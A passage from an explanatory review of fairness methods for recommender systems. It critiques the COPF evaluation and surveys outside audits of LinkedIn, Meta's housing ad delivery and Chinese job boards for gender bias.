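m + (Y − m)/e if the service shows the link, and m if it does not.

If m is 0.10, e is 0.25 and the link forms, the estimate is 0.10 + 0.90/0.25 = 3.7. This single value isn't a probability, but the average of such estimates is correct even if m is wrong, because the large corrections for links the service showed make up for the links it didn't show. These corrections also make the estimates noisy. If the service cuts random choice from 20 to 2 per cent, some candidates may have only a 0.1 per cent chance of appearing, and a correction can then be multiplied by up to 1,000 unless the system caps the multiplier.

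COPF uses the estimates to adjust the scores of candidate links. When the gap between groups exceeds a tolerance, it raises the scores of the group that benefits less, and it raises them more the longer the gap persists. It works on top of an existing recommender. Unlike F-UCB, it doesn't guarantee fairness in any given round.

Li and Zou tested COPF on recorded Wikipedia edits and product reviews, and on a simulated service with 600 users and 4,000 items. Each run had 60,000 rounds, with random choice falling from 20 to 2 per cent after the first third. The clearest improvement came in the simulation, with a recommender called GraphMixer. In the middle third, COPF reduced the average gap from 0.0103 to 0.0076 and the worst gap from 0.048 to 0.027. It also put the correct item in the top ten 42 per cent of the time, up from 30.

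On the Wikipedia data, with a different recommender, the average gap in the last third fell from 0.0090 to 0.0067. On the review data, it barely changed, from 0.0030 to 0.0029. These two datasets contain no personal attributes, so Li and Zou mostly grouped users and items by whether their ID numbers were odd or even. This grouping can test the software, but it can't show whether COPF reduces discrimination against a real group.

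The simulation doesn't show this either. A link forms when, and only when, the service shows the correct item. Every round has one correct item among 201 candidates, whichever group the user belongs to, so showing a candidate has an average benefit of 1/201, or about 0.005, in both groups. The true gap is therefore zero whatever the service shows. The measured gaps are larger than the benefit, so they must come from estimation error or from the weights COPF gives to different candidates. The lower figures probably reflect more stable estimates rather than fairer suggestions.

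The group adjustment also can't explain the better rankings in the simulation, because it adds the same amount to each of a user's candidate scores and leaves the order unchanged. The improvement more likely came from a separate step that corrects scores within each group.

### Evidence from live services

The papers on F-UCB, CCLB and COPF report no trials with users of a live service, and the methods for removing attributes used stored data. The PowerED trial involved real patients, but researchers applied counterfactual fairness only to its records. Most evidence from live recommenders therefore comes from outsiders who test a service without controlling its algorithm.

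The least reliable evidence comes from LinkedIn users who changed their gender settings. An AFP report in Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, quotes one entrepreneur who said her posts reached 244 per cent more people after she changed her pronouns, but GlobeSt's *Women Rethink How to Be Seen on LinkedIn* (2026) reports that other women saw no improvement or a drop. According to Social Media Today's *Does LinkedIn's algorithm promote male profiles over female?*, LinkedIn denies that gender or any other demographic setting determines reach. These users compared different posts at different times, so the changes may have had other causes. They also measured the reach of their own posts, which in a bandit problem concerns fairness to the arms rather than to the users who receive recommendations.

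After a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta introduced the Variance Reduction System to reduce discrimination in the delivery of housing advertisements. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out that the settlement terms are based on how often people see an advertisement, not how many different people see it. A thousand views by women could mean that a thousand women saw it once or that a hundred saw it ten times. Meta could therefore meet the terms without meaningfully improving individuals' access to housing.

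The most direct test of equal recommendations is an experiment on China's four largest job boards, which have over 100 million active job seekers a month. Zhang and Kuhn (2025), in *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, created pairs of profiles that were identical except for gender and a matching first name. They recorded the jobs recommended to each profile before it had done anything, then had the profiles apply for jobs and recorded how the recommendations changed.

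The men's and women's profiles got the same advertisements 87.6 per cent of the time. Jobs recommended to women paid 0.2 per cent less on average and required 0.9 per cent less experience. Their advertisements also used slightly more stereotypically feminine language, such as requests for patience or beauty. These differences appeared from the start, when the profiles differed only in gender and name, so Zhang and Kuhn conclude that the boards use gender as an input, which Chinese rules permit. They also found signs that the difference in feminine language grew once the profiles began applying for the recommended jobs.

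The boards are unfair by the strict standard of an unchanged list, although the average differences in pay and experience are small. The identical profiles hold education and experience fixed, so the experiment leaves out any influence that gender had on either. It also can't test for equal benefits in the sense of F-UCB or CCLB, because fictitious applicants never take jobs. The researchers could compare advertised wages, but they couldn't observe whether a real man and a real woman would have benefited equally from the same list.
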